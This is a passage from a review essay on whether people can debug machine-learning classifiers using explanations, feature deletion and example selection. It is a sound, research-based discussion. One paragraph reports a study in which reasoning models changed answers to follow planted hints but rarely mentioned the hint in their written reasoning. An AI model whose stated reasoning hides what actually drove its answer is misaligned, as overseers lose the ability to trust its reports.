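The interface also did not show participants why the classifier had made any particular prediction, which is the information that explanation-based debugging depends on. They saw only scores and examples of each word in use. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that explanations might change people's decisions. The crowd workers in the word-deletion experiment did see explanations, and their deletions improved a classifier on text from a different source. In the film-review experiment, the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews.

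Another limitation is that the program applied every choice, even when the participant was unsure. If a participant called a word irrelevant, the classifier stopped using it. The participants also had no stake in the result. Wu and colleagues were surprised that participants paid so little attention to the score, and wonder whether people would care more about it if the classifier were their own.

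They say they aren't dismissing interactive machine learning as a whole, but they hope to encourage caution with their observation that "simple local interventions are often a waste of the users' time". The evidence supports this for choosing words in sentiment classifiers, without explanations and with test data like the training data.

### Treating feedback as evidence instead of an order

Wu and colleagues recommend that systems treat what people say about features as uncertain evidence, which the model can weigh against the data. Daee and colleagues had already tried this, with much better results. They asked 48 students and researchers to help a model predict star ratings from Amazon reviews of kitchen products. They don't report how many of them knew about machine learning. The model had 824 possible keywords and only 500 training reviews.

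Participants moved a slider for each of 70 keywords to show how likely it was to be relevant, and could skip any they were unsure about. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's own estimates for the other. The program then combined the answers with the training data, so a low rating made the model less likely to use a keyword but didn't remove it.

The researchers left out three people who had answered too few questions or finished too fast. Feedback from the other 45 reduced the average squared error on 4,649 test reviews from 1.835 to 1.749 in the first group and 1.744 in the second. These reviews were not used in the editing, so people's judgements of single words can improve a model on new data.

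Daee and colleagues also found a way to correct for one kind of overfitting. A person who sees that the model considers "best" relevant is more likely to agree, and if the program then counts the answer as new evidence, it counts its own estimate twice. Their correction assumes that each person has already combined the model's estimate with what they know, and it divides the estimate out again. If p is the model's estimate and q is the person's answer, the person's own knowledge multiplies the odds that the keyword is relevant by

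[q/(1 − q)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

For "best", the model's estimate was 0.89 and the average answer was 0.90, so the factor is 9 ÷ 8.1, or 1.1. People had added almost nothing. For "recommend", the estimate was 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74, which gives a factor of 15. Here is what happens to each keyword if it is considered on its own:

| Keyword | Model's estimate | Average answer | Result if the answer counts as new evidence | Result after the correction |
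| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| best | 89% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| recommend | 16% | 74% | 35% | 74% |

Without the correction, the model becomes overconfident about "best" and learns too little about "recommend". The average error in the second group fell further with the correction, to 1.705, and predictions improved for all 22 people.

This experiment differed from the film-review one in several ways, so the sliders may not account for all of the improvement. Participants gave their feedback in a single round and never saw a score change in response. The model also had fewer training reviews than keywords, which left a lot for people to add. The result agrees with the simulations in which editing helped with 500 examples.

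*LIMEADE* (2020) describes another way to avoid deleting a feature outright. A user comments on the features in an explanation, and the system turns the advice into artificial training examples and retrains the model with them. If the advice is bad, real examples that contradict it can partly offset its effect.

### Asking for larger decisions

Wu and colleagues also suggest asking people for broader changes than keeping or deleting a word. Someone building a classifier to find documents about wildcats might do better to add a kind of feature that records which words have similar meanings than to list species one by one, so the classifier can connect "tiger" with "leopard". At present this takes an expert who can write code. Wu and colleagues also recommend having people check the training data and study the model's errors, since people can correct faulty data or add what is missing.

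*Orbit* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which Wu co-wrote, applies a similar idea to the systems that rank products in an online shop. In its example, a manager notices that a search for "30 quart coolers" returns coolers of other sizes. An engineer then gives more weight to exact matches in general, rather than correcting that one search. The program shows how this changes individual rankings, the overall measures and the results for particular groups of searches. The researchers report that the twelve practitioners who tried it explored more options and made better-informed decisions. This is a sensible way to show the wider effects of a change, but it doesn't test the original finding, because the practitioners were not choosing features for a classifier.

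Showing people more scores won't be enough. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for redrawing the curves of a generalized additive model, the readable kind of model in the pneumonia case. It updates the model's performance as people edit and lets them reverse any change. The updated scores should help people catch an accidental edit that ruins the model or harms one group of patients. They would not reveal that a long series of small edits had each raised the score by luck. The practitioners with the film reviews also saw a score for every choice. People are somewhat protected against lucky edits if they have a reason for each edit that doesn't depend on the score. When the researchers edited a model that predicts sepsis, they considered the effects of treatment and doctors' preference for false alarms over missed cases.

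Based on the film-review experiment and related work, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend that developers check that each update helps overall and doesn't undo earlier improvements. They also recommend relying on feedback from a group rather than from one person. Pooling feedback would reduce the random variation that Wu and colleagues saw between participants, but it would not remove a mistake that most people share.

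### Scores that healthcare workers could see

Unlike the film-review experiment, later experiments have let people without machine-learning training edit a real model while seeing explanations. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare workers to improve a model that predicts diabetes from eight variables, such as glucose level and age. They could leave out variables, exclude patients with values outside a chosen range, or let the program correct problems in the data. Of the 18 who saw explanations of both the model and its training data, 16 raised the model's accuracy.

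However, the accuracy that participants saw was measured on the test set. They had 15 minutes to make it as high as possible, could retrain the model as often as they liked, and had to return to their best version before finishing. The study had no further patients on which to check whether that version was really better. The dataset has 768 patients, so the test set must have been small. If it had 150, five lucky predictions would raise accuracy by more than three percentage points.

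A follow-up has the same weakness, as it describes no separate test on unseen patients. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, divided 74 healthcare workers into two equal groups. One chose variables and patients by hand, and the other could only accept or reject the program's automatic corrections. In the first group, 84% beat the model's original accuracy, compared with 67% in the second. About 71% of the first group's attempts succeeded, which is more than luck would easily explain. But Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that giving experts direct control may lead to overfitting.

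Wu and colleagues had suggested a reusable holdout set as a remedy for this. It limits how much people can learn about the data from each check, so that they can check many times without fitting the model to the data. A simpler precaution would have been to set aside some patients' data until everyone had finished, as Wu and colleagues did with their 2,500 reviews.

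## The case that explanations miss the faults nobody suspects

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what was wrong with the model before anyone read an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues chose newsgroups they knew to be full of junk words, and Sun and colleagues drew the green stars themselves. But a developer about to release a model may not know whether it has a fault or what that fault would look like. In a 2021 workshop talk, *Detecting model reliance on spurious signals is challenging*, Adebayo said that in fields like healthcare it is crucial to establish before release that a model doesn't rely on an unknown spurious signal. He also warned that the explanation methods people use for this may be inadequate.

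On this view, explanations are good for confirming a suspected fault but poor at revealing one that nobody suspects. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the tags on X-rays can collect images with and without tags and check whether the explanations differ. Without that suspicion, they would see a heatmap with several bright areas and have to decide which of them, if any, is a problem.

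### Four planted bugs

Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs in image classifiers for their 2020 paper and checked whether feature attributions would reveal each one. They tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. The others were gradient methods, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and modified back-propagation methods, which pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels.

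| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the attributions showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | Heatmaps gave weight to the background |
| Wrong labels | Switched the labels of 10% of the training pictures | Heatmaps for mislabelled pictures looked much the same as with the right labels |
| Damaged parameters | Reset the layers of a trained network to random values, starting from the top | Several modified back-propagation methods gave nearly the same heatmap as before |
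| Unfamiliar inputs | Showed pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits | Heatmaps often looked like those of a proper clothing classifier, though they mostly ranked the pixels differently |

The attributions therefore responded clearly to only one of the four bugs, the reliance on the background. The network had certainly learned that bug, since it gave the expected label to 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, with no animal. The researchers scored each heatmap by its visual similarity to an ideal one that put all the importance on the background, with a score of 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. When the researchers used a more lenient standard, each method's own heatmap for an empty background, every method scored at least 0.78. The scores depend a good deal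 on the standard, and both standards require knowing that the background is the problem.

The 54 quality testers in the same paper rated classifiers of dog breeds. More than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning, so this was not a test of non-experts. They relied mostly on the predicted breeds rather than the heatmaps, whether the model had learned from wrong labels, had damaged parameters, or was shown unfamiliar breeds.

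This was a sensible way to do the job. The wrong-label model in the human study had learned from completely random labels, and another had a randomly reset top layer, so anyone who could recognise a pug could see that something was wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds was harder to catch. The researchers tested it on pictures with the same misleading backgrounds it had trained on, so its predictions were presumably mostly right and only the heatmaps could warn people. Here are the average ratings, where 5 means "definitely" ready to sell:

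| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With two of the three attribution methods, people rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one, so the heatmaps did help, but with Integrated Gradients they rated it slightly higher. The paper's summary, that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions", is too strong for the first two methods and fair for the third. A whole background is also about the easiest spurious signal to recognise in a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on the predicted labels because they know about dogs, and might behave differently in a field where they can't tell whether an answer is right.

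### When the reader does not know what to look for

The group's next paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested whether explanations help users detect an artefact they don't already know about. It covered three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, concept activation (which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that a person has defined, such as stripes) and rankings of the training examples that most affected a prediction. The researchers planted artefacts in real images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially when it was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object.

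Explanations can miss a model's reliance on blur. A heatmap can mark the background as important, but it will look the same whether the model is using the scenery or its sharpness. Concept activation could test for blur, but only if someone had already thought of it.

The paper's measures compare explanations from a model trained with the artefact to those from a model trained without it. One measure uses ordinary pictures without the artefact to check whether explanations would reveal an unknown artefact. If both models' explanations look alike, a user who has only such pictures gets no warning. Another measure uses pictures containing the artefact to check for false alarms. If the explanations look alike here, a user might reject the model trained without the artefact, even though it is sound. Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attributions were prone to such false alarms, so a highlighted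 artefact is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

In their earlier paper, they were more hopeful about ranking training examples. In a small test with 50 pictures that had a planted background, an average of 91% of the top-ranked training pictures had the planted signal too. But that test started from pictures that contained the signal, and a developer who doesn't know about the signal may have no such pictures or may not know which ones they are.

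A missing signal can also cause an error, and an ordinary attribution can't mark something that isn't there. In a linear classifier, a word that doesn't occur always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) show the same problem with images. They put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep but not those of cows. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and then mistook many sheep without one for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, highlighted mainly the sheep. A developer would probably have concluded that the network was using the right part of the image.

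Bacha and George's method looks for the cause in the training pictures:

1. For the misclassified picture, work out which small change to the network's parameters would reduce the error. This is the gradient of the error.
2. Do the same for each training picture, and take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A value near 1 means that learning from the training picture also helps with the misclassified one, and a negative value means that it makes the error worse.
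3. For the most influential training pictures, measure how much the cosine changes when each pixel changes, and draw the result as a heatmap.

In Bacha and George's sheep example, this heatmap marked the red square. They also checked the method on a standard collection of small photographs. They kept only the 20% of a training picture's pixels that the method ranked highest, blanked out the rest and gave the network one more step of training. The error on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083, so the method does find pixels that matter. It also avoids the problem of the missing signal. But Bacha and George already knew about the square, and anyone looking through the sheep pictures would have noticed it too, so a less visible fault such as blur would be a harder test.

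*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questions the 2022 result, arguing that the earlier measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared across different kinds of explanation. Using its own measure, it finds that explanations often contain information about a model's reliance on a spurious signal, though frequently in a form that people can't perceive. If that is right, a program might be able to use explanations to detect faults that a human reader would miss. This would be useful to developers, but it gives little reason to hope that non-experts can find the faults by reading the explanations.

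### Heatmaps that follow whatever stands out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a reason to think that false alarms may be routine. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information. The third had no watermarks.

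The networks from the first version did rely on the clue. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but fell to 0.79 when cats and dogs had watermarks equally often. Networks from the second version scored 0.89 in both cases. If heatmaps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should look much more important for the first group than for the second.

Clark and colleagues tested this with five attribution methods. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture, so a ratio of 1 means the area was no more important than the picture as a whole. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't. They then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio came from the test picture and how much from the network's training. The ranges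 cover the five methods.

| Networks compared | Explained by whether the test picture has a watermark | Explained by the version the network trained on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark a clue, and watermark uninformative | 61–70% | 2–3% |
| All three versions | 45–67% | 8–31% |

The larger figures in the bottom right corner aren't evidence that the heatmaps work, because the networks that gave the watermark the most importance had never seen it in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which has no connection to any network, also picked out the watermark.

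The researchers then reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But with two of the five methods, the watermark now made its area look less important instead of more, whatever the network had trained on. In a second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, the clue was overall brightness. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not the network had learned to use it.

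In the horse pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted the tag that named the source. Clark and colleagues' tests included the same attribution method with the same settings, and their results suggest that it might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. The diagnosis was still right, because adding the tag to a picture of a car made the classifier call it a horse. People usually give the heatmap too much credit for this diagnosis and the editing test too little.

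I would not read the 2–3% as proof that heatmaps have nothing to do with the model.

The study used one type of network and the methods' default settings. It also ignored the sign of each pixel's score, so a watermark that always counted towards "dog" looked the same as one that sometimes counted towards "dog" and sometimes against it. The AUC of the networks that had never seen a watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared, so some of the importance the methods gave the watermark may reflect a real influence. But a person inspecting a single network would see a bright watermark in all three cases and couldn't tell which case it was.

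In the second version of the data, a network may have a good reason to use the watermark. Suppose one pixel has the value s + w, where s is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and w is the brightness that a watermark adds. Another pixel shows only w. The network can recover s by subtracting the second pixel from the first. For a cat with w = 3, the pixels are 2 and 3, and the network gives the correct score of −1. An attribution gives the second pixel a score of −3, the largest in magnitude in the picture, although that pixel alone carries no information about the animal. If a reader had it removed, the score would be +2, and the network would classify the cat as a dog. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a model for using one is unnecessary and may make it less accurate.

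### Accurate explanations that people still misread

Better attribution methods would solve only part of the problem if people couldn't use the results. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They showed each person jagged line charts, each 200 points long, that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Charts in class A had a peak added in a certain 30-point stretch, and charts in class B had a valley added there. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the right stretch.

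Each person practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. One group saw heatmaps centred on the correct stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlighted area so that it overlapped the correct stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Afterwards, everyone described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

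| Overlap | Average accuracy | Difference from 100% overlap, in standard deviations | Named the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 (inconclusive) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, the highlight was off by only nine points, yet people lost about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. In the two worst groups, nobody got more than 75% right. Many of these people didn't realise how badly they were doing, since 40% of those with 70% overlap and 37% of those with 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps.

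Even with those explanations, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and most of the rest stayed near chance. A heatmap shows where to look, but the reader still has to work out how the model uses what is there. The AI in this experiment was always right, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a flawed rule. The researchers also chose a task in which ordinary knowledge was useless, so the results are a poor guide to the newsgroup classifier, where people can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion without inferring a rule. The results probably apply better to signals like blur, where seeing the right area isn't enough.

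Showing people more of a model can make its mistakes harder to see. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), in which people worked with a linear model that predicted housing prices. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions, but seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes. The researchers suspected that this was because the screen showed too much information. The data scientists who trusted their charts too much had a similar problem, though the housing study is stronger evidence because it had a comparison group that didn't see the weights.

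### Non-experts who caught more wrong predictions

A different kind of explanation has somewhat helped non-experts catch errors. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to check a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. For each digit, participants saw three training examples from the class the classifier had predicted and rated the prediction's correctness from 1 to 5. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong.

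One group saw the examples that the classifier treated as most similar to the digit. The other saw typical examples of the predicted class. To choose these, Ford and Keane first made a standard picture of each class by taking the median of every pixel across its training examples. They used LIME and a global attribution method to find the regions that mattered most for the class. Each candidate example then got a score of

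L = Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where N is the candidate, P is the standard picture, and each Mᵢ keeps one important region and blanks out the rest. The three examples with the lowest scores were the ones most like the standard picture in the places that mattered. When the classifier is wrong, typical examples tend to look clearly different from the digit in question, whereas the most similar ones may share its oddities.

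People who saw typical examples gave wrong predictions an average rating of 2.49, compared with 2.83 in the other group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Both groups rated correct predictions almost the same (4.33 and 4.35), so the people who saw typical examples hadn't simply become more suspicious. They also judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% in the other group (about two more out of 36), and took 13 seconds per digit instead of 16.

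This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, even to people who can't read the script. It doesn't show how much examples help, because everyone saw some. The task was also to spot wrong predictions, and a model that relies on a spurious signal can be right for as long as the signal lasts. Typical examples might still expose some hidden faults. When Bacha and George's network correctly labelled a sheep without a red square, the typical sheep from its training data would all have had one, and a person comparing the pictures might well have asked why. When the network mistook a sheep for a cow, the examples would have been cows, which had no square either. Ford and Keane's classifier had no planted fault of this kind, so the idea remains untested.

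### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation anyone can read without training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reports what drove the answer. They added hints to questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the real cause. Newer models may do better or worse, and the figures come from hints the researchers wrote themselves. People have some of the same difficulty. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 people predicted the simulated AI well with fully correct heatmaps, but only 12 of them could name the pattern. Written reasoning can still raise a suspicion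 when it mentions something odd, but the lack of such a mention is not evidence that nothing is wrong. The researchers found the hints' influence by asking the same question with and without them, which works only for a cause someone has already thought of.

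## When human knowledge adds something the training data lack

Crowd workers improved the newsgroup classifier by deleting words, but trained practitioners who deleted words from a film-review classifier did not improve it. Both results make sense if people's feature choices help only when they know something that the training data don't show. This can happen when the data come from a different source than the one where the model will be used, or when there are too few examples to separate real patterns from coincidences. Collecting more examples from the same source would fix only the second problem.

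### What the word "Posting" was worth

"Posting" occurred in 22% of the newsgroup training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the two classes are the same size, 1,000 messages divide like this:

| | Atheism | Christianity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With "Posting" | 218 | 2 |
| Without "Posting" | 282 | 498 |

The word is 99 times as common in atheism messages as in Christian ones. A naive Bayes classifier that records which words are present would therefore multiply the odds of atheism by 99 whenever a message contained it, which adds ln 99, or about 4.6, to the log-odds. Ribeiro and colleagues used a different kind of classifier, so 4.6 measures how strong the evidence looks in the training data, not the weight their classifier gave the word.

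The 4.6 that "Posting" adds to the log-odds of atheism can outweigh strong evidence from the other words in a message. Suppose those words put the log-odds at −3, which means a 95% chance of Christianity. "Posting" raises the total to +1.6, or an 83% chance of atheism. That is correct for a newsgroup message if the words are independent, as naive Bayes assumes. But on web pages where "Posting" is equally common in both classes, the word is no evidence, and the chance of atheism remains 5%.

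| Texts with "Posting" whose other words total −3 | Classified correctly with "Posting" | Classified correctly after deleting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the newsgroups | 83% | 17% |
| From a source where "Posting" means nothing | 5% | 95% |

The same deletion hurts performance badly in one row and improves it substantially in the other. The hand-cleaned classifier showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, losing 5.4 percentage points on newsgroup messages and gaining 11.7 on web pages.

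An algorithm given only newsgroup messages can't determine which row will apply. A person can, by recognising "Posting" as part of a message header and knowing that web pages don't have such headers. If the word were still three times as common in atheism texts outside newsgroups, the right weight would be ln 3, or 1.1, so both keeping the old weight and deleting the word would be wrong. Asking people whether to keep or delete a word can't capture that kind of knowledge.

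### Why the two experiments disagree

The two best-known experiments on deleting words differ in almost every respect.

| | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | Wu and colleagues, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose | Crowd workers without machine-learning training | 25 students and researchers with machine-learning training |
| What they saw | 10 messages at a time, with LIME's 10-word explanations | One word or phrase at a time, with 10 extracts and the F1 with and without it |
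| Starting model | Support vector machine, 57.3% accurate on the web pages | Random forest, with an F1 of 0.774 on the test reviews |
| Test data | Web pages, a different source from the training messages | Reviews from the same collection as the training reviews |
| Result | Much better accuracy, shown only in a graph | F1 of 0.763, not a significant change |

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so any account of which ones mattered is an inference.

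The disagreement most likely comes from the test data. If Ribeiro and colleagues had tested the crowd workers' classifiers on newsgroup messages, the deletions would probably have looked harmful, as the hand cleaning did. The film-review test had the opposite bias, because it couldn't show the benefit of removing a word that would mislead the classifier elsewhere. For example, if an actor appeared in several well-reviewed films in the collection, deleting the actor's name might help with reviews of other films but would lower the classifier's accuracy on the 2,500 test reviews.

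The number of irrelevant words probably mattered too. The crowd workers had many to remove from the newsgroup classifier. The practitioners judged the 56 most informative words and phrases in film reviews and deleted half of them, even though many of the 56 were presumably ordinary words of praise or complaint.

Only the crowd workers saw explanations, but it is hard to tell whether that made a difference, because the practitioners' list already consisted of words strongly linked to the label.

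Training in machine learning doesn't easily explain the results, since the people without it did better. The choice of algorithm doesn't easily explain them either, because editing had no clear effect on random forests or support vector machines in Wu and colleagues' simulations.

If this reading is right, the experiments don't contradict each other, because the film-review result is weak evidence about whether people can repair a classifier that has learned a correlation which won't hold in new data.

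### When there are too few examples

People may also know things that a larger dataset would show. Suppose a word has nothing to do with the label and occurs in 8% of documents. In 50 documents it will turn up about four times, and there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four have the same label. If there are 800 such words, about 100 of them will seem to predict the label perfectly. In 5,000 documents the same word will turn up about 400 times, and the chance of even a 60–40 split is below 1 in 10,000. Knowing that the word is irrelevant therefore helps much more with 50 documents than with 5,000.

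Raghavan and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues summarise, studied this situation in active learning, where a program chooses the documents that would be most useful for a person to label next. They had at most 50 labelled documents. They compared the words people considered relevant with those that ranked highest on information gain, and concluded that people can recognise important features. In a simulation, choosing features as well as labelling documents gave better results than labelling alone. Wu and colleagues object that the evaluation had no separate development and test sets, which makes it hard to know how well the classifiers would work on new documents.

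Das and colleagues found a smaller benefit when real people labeled the features. According to Wu and colleagues, ideal feature labels derived from information gain sped up active learning and improved the models, but labels from end users helped less. Some algorithms that used feature labels did worse than algorithms that ignored them. So people's knowledge can make up for a shortage of examples, but people are less reliable than a simulated user who always gives the best answer.

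The people in Das and colleagues' study could also suggest features that the program didn't have. In Flock, a system that Cheng and Bernstein described in 2015, crowd workers propose features and a learning algorithm sets the weight of each one. Wu and colleagues cite Flock as further evidence that people are poor at setting numerical weights.

A proposed feature can give the model new information, while deleting a feature only removes information. But the algorithm still learns the weights from the training data. If the crowd proposed a feature as misleading as "Posting", the algorithm would give it a high weight, and a person would still have to notice that the feature was misleading.

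### Useful words that look wrong

People who delete whatever looks irrelevant will also delete some good features. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories. They found that "problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". The classifiers used single words as features, so they couldn't distinguish this from a complaint. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative review, because customers expect a part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't.

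Qu and colleagues asked 300 crowd workers about words of this kind, using only words whose removal significantly worsened a classifier. Each worker said whether a word pointed to a positive or negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Fifty workers saw only the word itself. They got the direction right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and they both got the direction right and accepted the word as strong evidence only about 25% of the time.

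In about a quarter of cases, people understood which class the word indicated but still didn't want the system to rely on it. The figures don't show how many of those who got the class wrong would also have rejected the word, so the total share of rejections could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The researchers chose these words because they were puzzling, so people wouldn't necessarily delete the same share of a classifier's good features. Refusing to call a word strong evidence is also milder than deleting it, and deleting one word may cause only a small loss, even if that loss is statistically significant.

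The other workers had help. Some saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. Others saw 25 reviews of each kind, or common phrases such as "5 minutes to install". The pie chart made people's answers more accurate, but it didn't help them explain why the word was a clue, and they didn't find it more understandable or trustworthy than having no help. People did best with both the pie chart and either the reviews or the phrases.

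However, a pie chart would be a poor guide to whether "Posting" is a good feature. It would show that 99% of the messages containing the word were about atheism, which might well persuade people to keep it. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a feature without understanding why it works. Testing on held-out data from the same source would not reveal the problem either, because "Posting" would predict atheism there too.

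A person telling "Posting" from "problems" needs to know why each word is predictive and whether that reason will hold where the model is used. Example texts help by showing that one word comes from a header and the other from phrases like "without any problems". Even with examples, the answer depends on where the model is used. In Qu and colleagues' data, "minutes" was a good sign for car products, which people installed in minutes, but a bad sign for pet products, which broke in minutes. The word is a sound feature in a classifier for either category, but it would be spurious if a company trained a model on car products and then used it for pet products.

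A program can find many of the puzzling words in advance. Qu and colleagues used a language model to predict whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative, and its predictions correlated closely with people's judgments (0.91). A debugging tool could use such predictions to flag words whose weight conflicts with their apparent meaning, and show example texts before letting anyone delete those words.

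### Choosing features by name alone

If people choose good features mainly by using prior knowledge, it should be possible to choose them without seeing an explanation of any model. Language models make this easy to test because they have broad general knowledge and researchers can control exactly what information they receive. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models a description of a prediction task and the names of the features, but none of the training data. In the simplest version, the language model scored one feature at a time from 0 to 1, for example the importance of blood pressure for predicting heart failure. The researchers then trained an ordinary prediction model on the features with the highest scores.

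They tested this on 14 small datasets, with about 10 to 70 features each, and seven large ones, with about 3,000 each. The features chosen by GPT-4, the strongest language model they tested, worked about as well as those chosen by standard algorithms, such as the lasso, that had access to the data. Memorisation alone can't explain this, because the results held on datasets published after GPT-4's training data ended. The smallest model they tested was much less reliable, and on one dataset of basketball players it did little better than choosing at random. *LLM-FS-Agent* (2025) also describes this kind of selection as strongly dependent on model size, and mentions a variant that looks up outside information for specialised fields such as medicine.

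Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, tested how much feature names contribute. A fairly small language model chose features for six datasets from their names and summary statistics, such as averages and ranges. The researchers gave it the real names in one condition, meaningless labels in another, and real names attached to the wrong columns of data in a third. The model had to choose the same number of features each time. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in a numerical outcome that the final predictions account for, and the figures for wrong names are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

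| Names the language model saw | Average R², three datasets with numerical outcomes | Average AUC, three classification datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.556 | 0.775 |
| Attached to the wrong columns | 0.395 | 0.767 |
| Meaningless labels | 0.359 | 0.759 |

Real names helped a lot with numerical outcomes and very little with classification. Memar and colleagues warn that misleading names can lead to poor choices. In their clearest example, a dataset of house prices, R² was 0.886 with the real names and 0.542 with the wrong ones. On average, though, wrong names did slightly better than no names, so it isn't clear how general this danger is.

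Standard algorithms did better than the small language model even when they kept only a third of the features. One reached an average AUC of 0.890 on the classification datasets, compared with 0.799 for a version of the small model trained specially for the task. A much larger language model came closer, at 0.878, but it kept 61% of the features. Keeping every feature had the best average rank of the ten approaches in the main comparison. This fits the film-review result, since removing features often helps little when the test data resemble the training data.

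Prior knowledge should be worth more when examples are scarce. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) describes feature selection as particularly well suited to language models in that situation, but warns that an earlier method, LLM-Lasso, can depend too heavily on the language model's output. Its approach turns that output into starting probabilities that each feature belongs in the predictive model, which the data can then revise. Daee and colleagues treated people's answers about product reviews in a similar way.

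None of these studies tested the chosen features on data from a different source, where knowledge from outside the data should matter most. Jeong and colleagues list as a limitation that their method may fail when the patterns in a dataset don't match what the feature names suggest, for instance because of how the examples were selected. Ignoring such patterns is a limitation only if the model will be used on data that share them, and is otherwise an advantage. A language model given only the word "Posting" and the task of telling atheism from Christianity would probably give the word a low score, and so avoid the fault without any explanation.

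Feature names alone would not have revealed the problem with the pneumonia model, which treated asthma as protective. Asthma sounds highly relevant to whether a pneumonia patient will die, so a language model or a doctor choosing from a list of names would almost certainly keep it. People may therefore not need explanations to find a feature that doesn't belong in the model, but they may need them to find a sensible feature that has the wrong effect.

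### An experiment to separate explanations from prior knowledge

Existing studies cover only part of the comparison that would settle this.

| | Test data like the training data | Test data from another source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People saw explanations | Smith-Renner and colleagues: accuracy rose | Ribeiro and colleagues: accuracy rose |
| People did not see explanations | Smith-Renner and colleagues: accuracy rose by nearly the same amount. Wu and colleagues: F1 did not rise | Apparently untested |

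The studies in the left-hand column suggest that explanations add little, but they don't fairly test whether explanations help people repair a model. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment, people suggested words to make up for a shortage of examples, rather than removing bad words.

The newsgroup classifier would be a good starting point for testing the missing combination. An experimenter could randomly divide crowd workers into three groups that see the same messages:

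1. The first group sees LIME's words for each message, with the direction and size of each word's influence.
2. The second sees the same words in random order, without being told how the classifier uses them.
3. The third sees an equally long list of the most common words in the messages.

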